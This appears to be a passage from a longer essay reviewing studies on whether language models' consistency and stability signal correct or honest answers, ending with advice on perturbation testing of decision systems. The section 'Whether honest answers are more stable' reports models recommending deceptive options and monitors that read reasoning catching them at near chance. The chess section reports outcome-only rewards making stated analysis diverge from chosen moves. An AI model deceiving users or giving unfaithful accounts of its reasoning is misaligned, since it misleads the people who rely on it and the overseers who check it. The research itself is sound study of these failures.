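Developers often have a language model check its own work, which is useful only if the model applies the same standard when checking as when writing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how often models do this. It describes tests in which a model is asked to write something with a stated property, and the same model is then asked whether the result has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, for example by changing 3 + 5 to 3 + 15, and then solves it. In another, it gives a right answer with deliberately flawed reasoning and later judges whether the reasoning is flawed.

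They applied 12 such tests to 10 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using questions from five benchmarks. The 3,951 results covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks. To make the tests comparable, they corrected each agreement rate for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

Scores are corrected for chance, so a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test scores (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. Average scores varied a lot between tests, from 0.91 for detecting a false item that the model had put in a list of attributes to slightly below 0 for recognising that an explanation was incomplete when the model had deliberately left it that way. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92% of runs agreed with the most common result, so random variation explains little of these results.

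Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with real mistakes. They used a separate dataset of physician-confirmed medical errors by language models, which also recorded which models repeated each error. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, they used the model's self-consistency and its accuracy on medical exam questions about that concept to predict the share of errors it repeated. The more consistent models repeated more of the errors.

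The coefficient on self-consistency was 1.116, so a score 0.2 higher multiplies the predicted odds of repeating an error by e^(0.2 × 1.116), or about 1.25. A model that repeats 30% of the errors would be expected to repeat about 35% if its score were 0.2 higher.

The 440 observations come from only ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 440 independent observations would be. The p-value was below 0.000001 when the standard errors allowed for correlation between observations on the same concept, but 0.036 when they also allowed for correlation between observations on the same model (two-way clustering). Even 0.036 may be too low, because two-way clustering tends to understate uncertainty when there are as few groups as this.

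The link also appears only when different models are compared with each other. When Mancoridis and Hitzig added model fixed effects, which compare each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147 with a p-value of 0.66. A model was not detectably worse on the concepts it applied more consistently, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the analysis as observational, so it does not show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

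A model's tendency to agree with whatever it is told could explain both results. In the tests that ask a model to judge its own reasoning, the consistent answer is always "yes", so a model with this tendency would score well. The same tendency could lead it to accept a dangerous assumption in a patient's question. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

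The link weakened considerably when they left out the test on incomplete explanations. They say this test measures whether a model endorses incomplete reasoning, and they connect it to models that give roughly the right medical advice but omit a warning. But a model scores higher when it recognises that the reasoning is incomplete, which ought to help it notice a missing warning. This makes their explanation hard to accept, although it doesn't undermine the correlation itself.

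Paleka and colleagues found the reverse among language-model forecasters, where more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore accompany either good or bad judgement, depending on the task and the measure. A hospital choosing between two models with similar exam scores should not pick one just because its answers are more consistent.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

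A stable decision may rest on unsound reasoning even when it is correct, as language models that grade mathematics show. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and kept the right answer but damaged the reasoning by removing a necessary step, shuffling the steps, deleting a fact from the question or replacing the argument with a circular one. Models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade.

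All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, OpenAI's o1 deducted marks from 25.2% of the solutions and GPT-5 from 51.6%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, deducted marks from 83.4%.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution is that there must be 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had not written.

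If a grade stays at 3 when nonsense replaces the argument, it is stable under a change that should have affected it. Sun and colleagues think the models often compute the answer themselves and give the solution credit for matching it. They tested this on open-weight models by replacing the internal activity produced by the right answer with the activity produced by a wrong answer. The verdict often changed, which is good evidence that the answer affects how the models evaluate the reasoning.

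The 195 people tested scored 80.8% on solving problems and 74.5% on detecting the damaged reasoning. Comparing them with the models is not quite fair, because the people got only the easier problems. People were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect disagreement about how much a solution can leave out, though this does not explain the error on the circular argument about trucks.

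Training can widen the gap between the quality of a model's answers and the quality of its reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess, where a strong chess engine can check many of the claims in a written analysis. The models first learned from example analyses that estimated the chance of winning with each candidate move and then picked the best one. Further training rewarded either the right move alone or the right move together with accurate claims. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-8B.

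| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Move matches the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Examples, then rewards for the right move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Examples, then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Training that rewarded only the model's choice of move more than doubled its accuracy but made its analysis worse. Before this training, the model nearly always picked the move its own analysis favoured, but it was right only about a fifth of the time. An auditor who measured only internal consistency would have preferred this earlier, much less accurate version.

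The written analysis may not have produced the move, so these figures describe the stated reasoning better than the model's internal process. In this experiment, rewarding accurate claims improved the analysis without reducing accuracy, but it depended on an engine that could check the claims, and most loan decisions have nothing similar.

### Wrong answers that do not waver

Stability is not a reliable sign that a model's answer is correct. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured stability on competition mathematics by cutting a model's reasoning short at some point, having the model finish it many times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. Correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, and models could settle on a wrong answer very early. The paper supports this with individual examples and does not give an overall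 rate.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in 33.8% of a small model's errors on multiple-choice questions about images, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead at every later check. The figure covers only errors, so it does not show whether wrong answers settle earlier than right ones.

Models do not always commit to an answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model stopped after its first step gave the right answer in only 3.5% of the trials that it got right when allowed to finish. The later steps evidently contributed to most of its correct answers.

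A model can also make the same mistake nearly every time a query is repeated. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open-weight model whether to walk or drive in a situation where driving was the right answer. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, across five prompts and with extended reasoning both on and off. An operator who treated agreement between runs as a measure of confidence would have been almost certain of the wrong answer.

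Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether written reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. He used two sizes of a model that can answer with or without written reasoning, so each size had the same weights in both conditions. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random would be identical. If five wrong answers consist of three 12s and two 15s, the chance is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 40%.

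Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by 13 percentage points in the middle of the range. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. The result also held for only those problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in both conditions. This check matters because reasoning models make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may be on different problems.

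Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Wrong answers became rarer but more alike. An operator who takes the most common of several answers benefits from errors being rarer but is hurt by their being more alike, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Other evidence supports using stability as a sign of correctness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut off a model's reasoning and had the model write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, reasoning that had led to a right answer reproduced its answer more often than reasoning that had led to a wrong one. When one right and one wrong piece of reasoning on the same problem are compared, the right one is more stable between 54% and 80%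 of the time, depending on the combination, against 50% expected by chance. The signal could help to choose between answers at 80% but is nearly worthless at 54%.

*How Language Models Fail* (2026) distinguishes failures in which a model repeats the same wrong answer from failures in which its answers vary between runs. Repeating the query can reveal failures that vary, but it can't distinguish a consistently wrong answer from a consistently right one.

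### Whether honest answers are more stable

Stability might also help to identify honest answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models recommend either an honest or a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty had a downside. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and the person would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they reasoned first.

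Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas, generated new answers to the same text and added noise to the models' internal activity. Each test reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. They conclude that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal space, so that almost any disturbance tends to push the model back towards honesty.

Part of this difference would appear in any model that usually recommends honesty. Suppose a model randomly picks the honest option on 80% of runs for every dilemma. The next run will differ 20% of the time after an honest answer and 80% of the time after a deceptive one, even though neither kind of answer is inherently more stable.

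A further experiment by Yuan and colleagues is less open to this objection. After each sentence of reasoning, they checked which option the model would choose if it had to stop there, using equal numbers of runs that switched to honesty and to deception. The model stayed with the deceptive option for shorter stretches than the honest one, even in runs that ended with the deceptive option. This supports their explanation, but only for models whose training had already made honesty the usual answer, since a model trained to deceive might stay with the deceptive option just as steadily.

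Although an unstable recommendation is a reason to look again, a stable one is not proof of honesty. Reading the reasoning may not help much either. From the reasoning alone, another model correctly predicted about 97% of honest recommendations but only 53% of deceptive ones, which is about the same as guessing. In these experiments, a recommendation counts as deceptive if it recommends a dishonest act to the user, which is different from lying to the user.

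### Sound reasoning that changes its answer

An unstable decision does not necessarily mean the reasoning is unsound, either. Suppose the loan score weighs savings and debt exactly as it should, and an applicant has savings of 1.0 and debt of 0.74. Her score is 0.6 − 0.592 = 0.008, so the lender approves her. If the recorded debt has a typical error of 0.05, the score has a typical error of 0.04, and the lender would approve her on only about 58% of records. Two independent records of the same debt would lead to different decisions almost half the time.

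Nothing is wrong with the reasoning. Any rule that turns a continuous score into yes or no has a boundary, and small errors will reverse some decisions close to it. The first applicant has debt of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, so an error would have to be five times the typical size to reverse the approval.

A tester should therefore check where the flips occur. If they are mostly near the decision boundary, ordinary uncertainty may explain them. A flip in a clear case is much stronger evidence of a fault. For a language model that gives no score, repeating the original query shows roughly how close a case is to the boundary, although the model can also be consistently wrong about the case.

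Some decisions flip because the supposedly irrelevant change carried information, as the new closing sentence may have done in the dilemma about caffeinated tea. Sound systems therefore usually, but not always, keep their decisions, which is why the example above had 95% of them pass.

### Changing relevant and irrelevant facts separately

A system that refuses every applicant passes every test that changes only irrelevant facts. It fails when a tester changes a fact that should alter the decision, such as by clearing an applicant's debts. A useful set of tests therefore includes both kinds of change and keeps them separate.

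| System | Wording changed, or picture slightly blurred | Reference number changed, or tag removed | Debts cleared, or horse removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system | Same decision | Same decision | New decision |
| Lender that refuses everyone | Same | Same | Same |
| Table of reference numbers | Same | New | Same |
| Classifier that reads the tag | Same | New | Same |

Rewording the input does not separate any of these systems. Making a relevant change separates the sound system from all the others, even if the tester never guesses what the shortcut is. Suppose 90% of sound systems and 30% of shortcut systems respond correctly to a relevant change, independently of how they do on rewording. Passing both tests then raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to 78%, while passing the rewording test alone raises it only to 54%.

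Chun and Elkins added a hardship story to one version of their loan case and raised the credit score in another. Without the credit score version, the low flip rate for the stories would have been weaker evidence, since a model that always refused the loan could have ignored every story. Le and colleagues similarly separate strong edits from negligible ones when they test stated reasoning.

A model can respond to a relevant fact in the wrong direction, as the pneumonia model does with asthma. The tester therefore has to specify beforehand which way the decision should move and, if possible, how far. A tester of a loan model can fairly safely require that paying off debt never turns an approval into a refusal. But a tester of the pneumonia model who relied only on the hospital's records would expect the same wrong answer that the model gives.

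Relevant and irrelevant facts also tend to occur together, which is how a system learns a shortcut. The tester needs pictures of horses without the tag and pictures with the tag but no horse. Editing can supply both, but the edited pictures may be off-distribution. Real pictures with only the horse or only the tag are safer where they exist. About four fifths of the horse photographs in that collection had no tag, so the classifier's results on those pictures alone would have been a good place to start.
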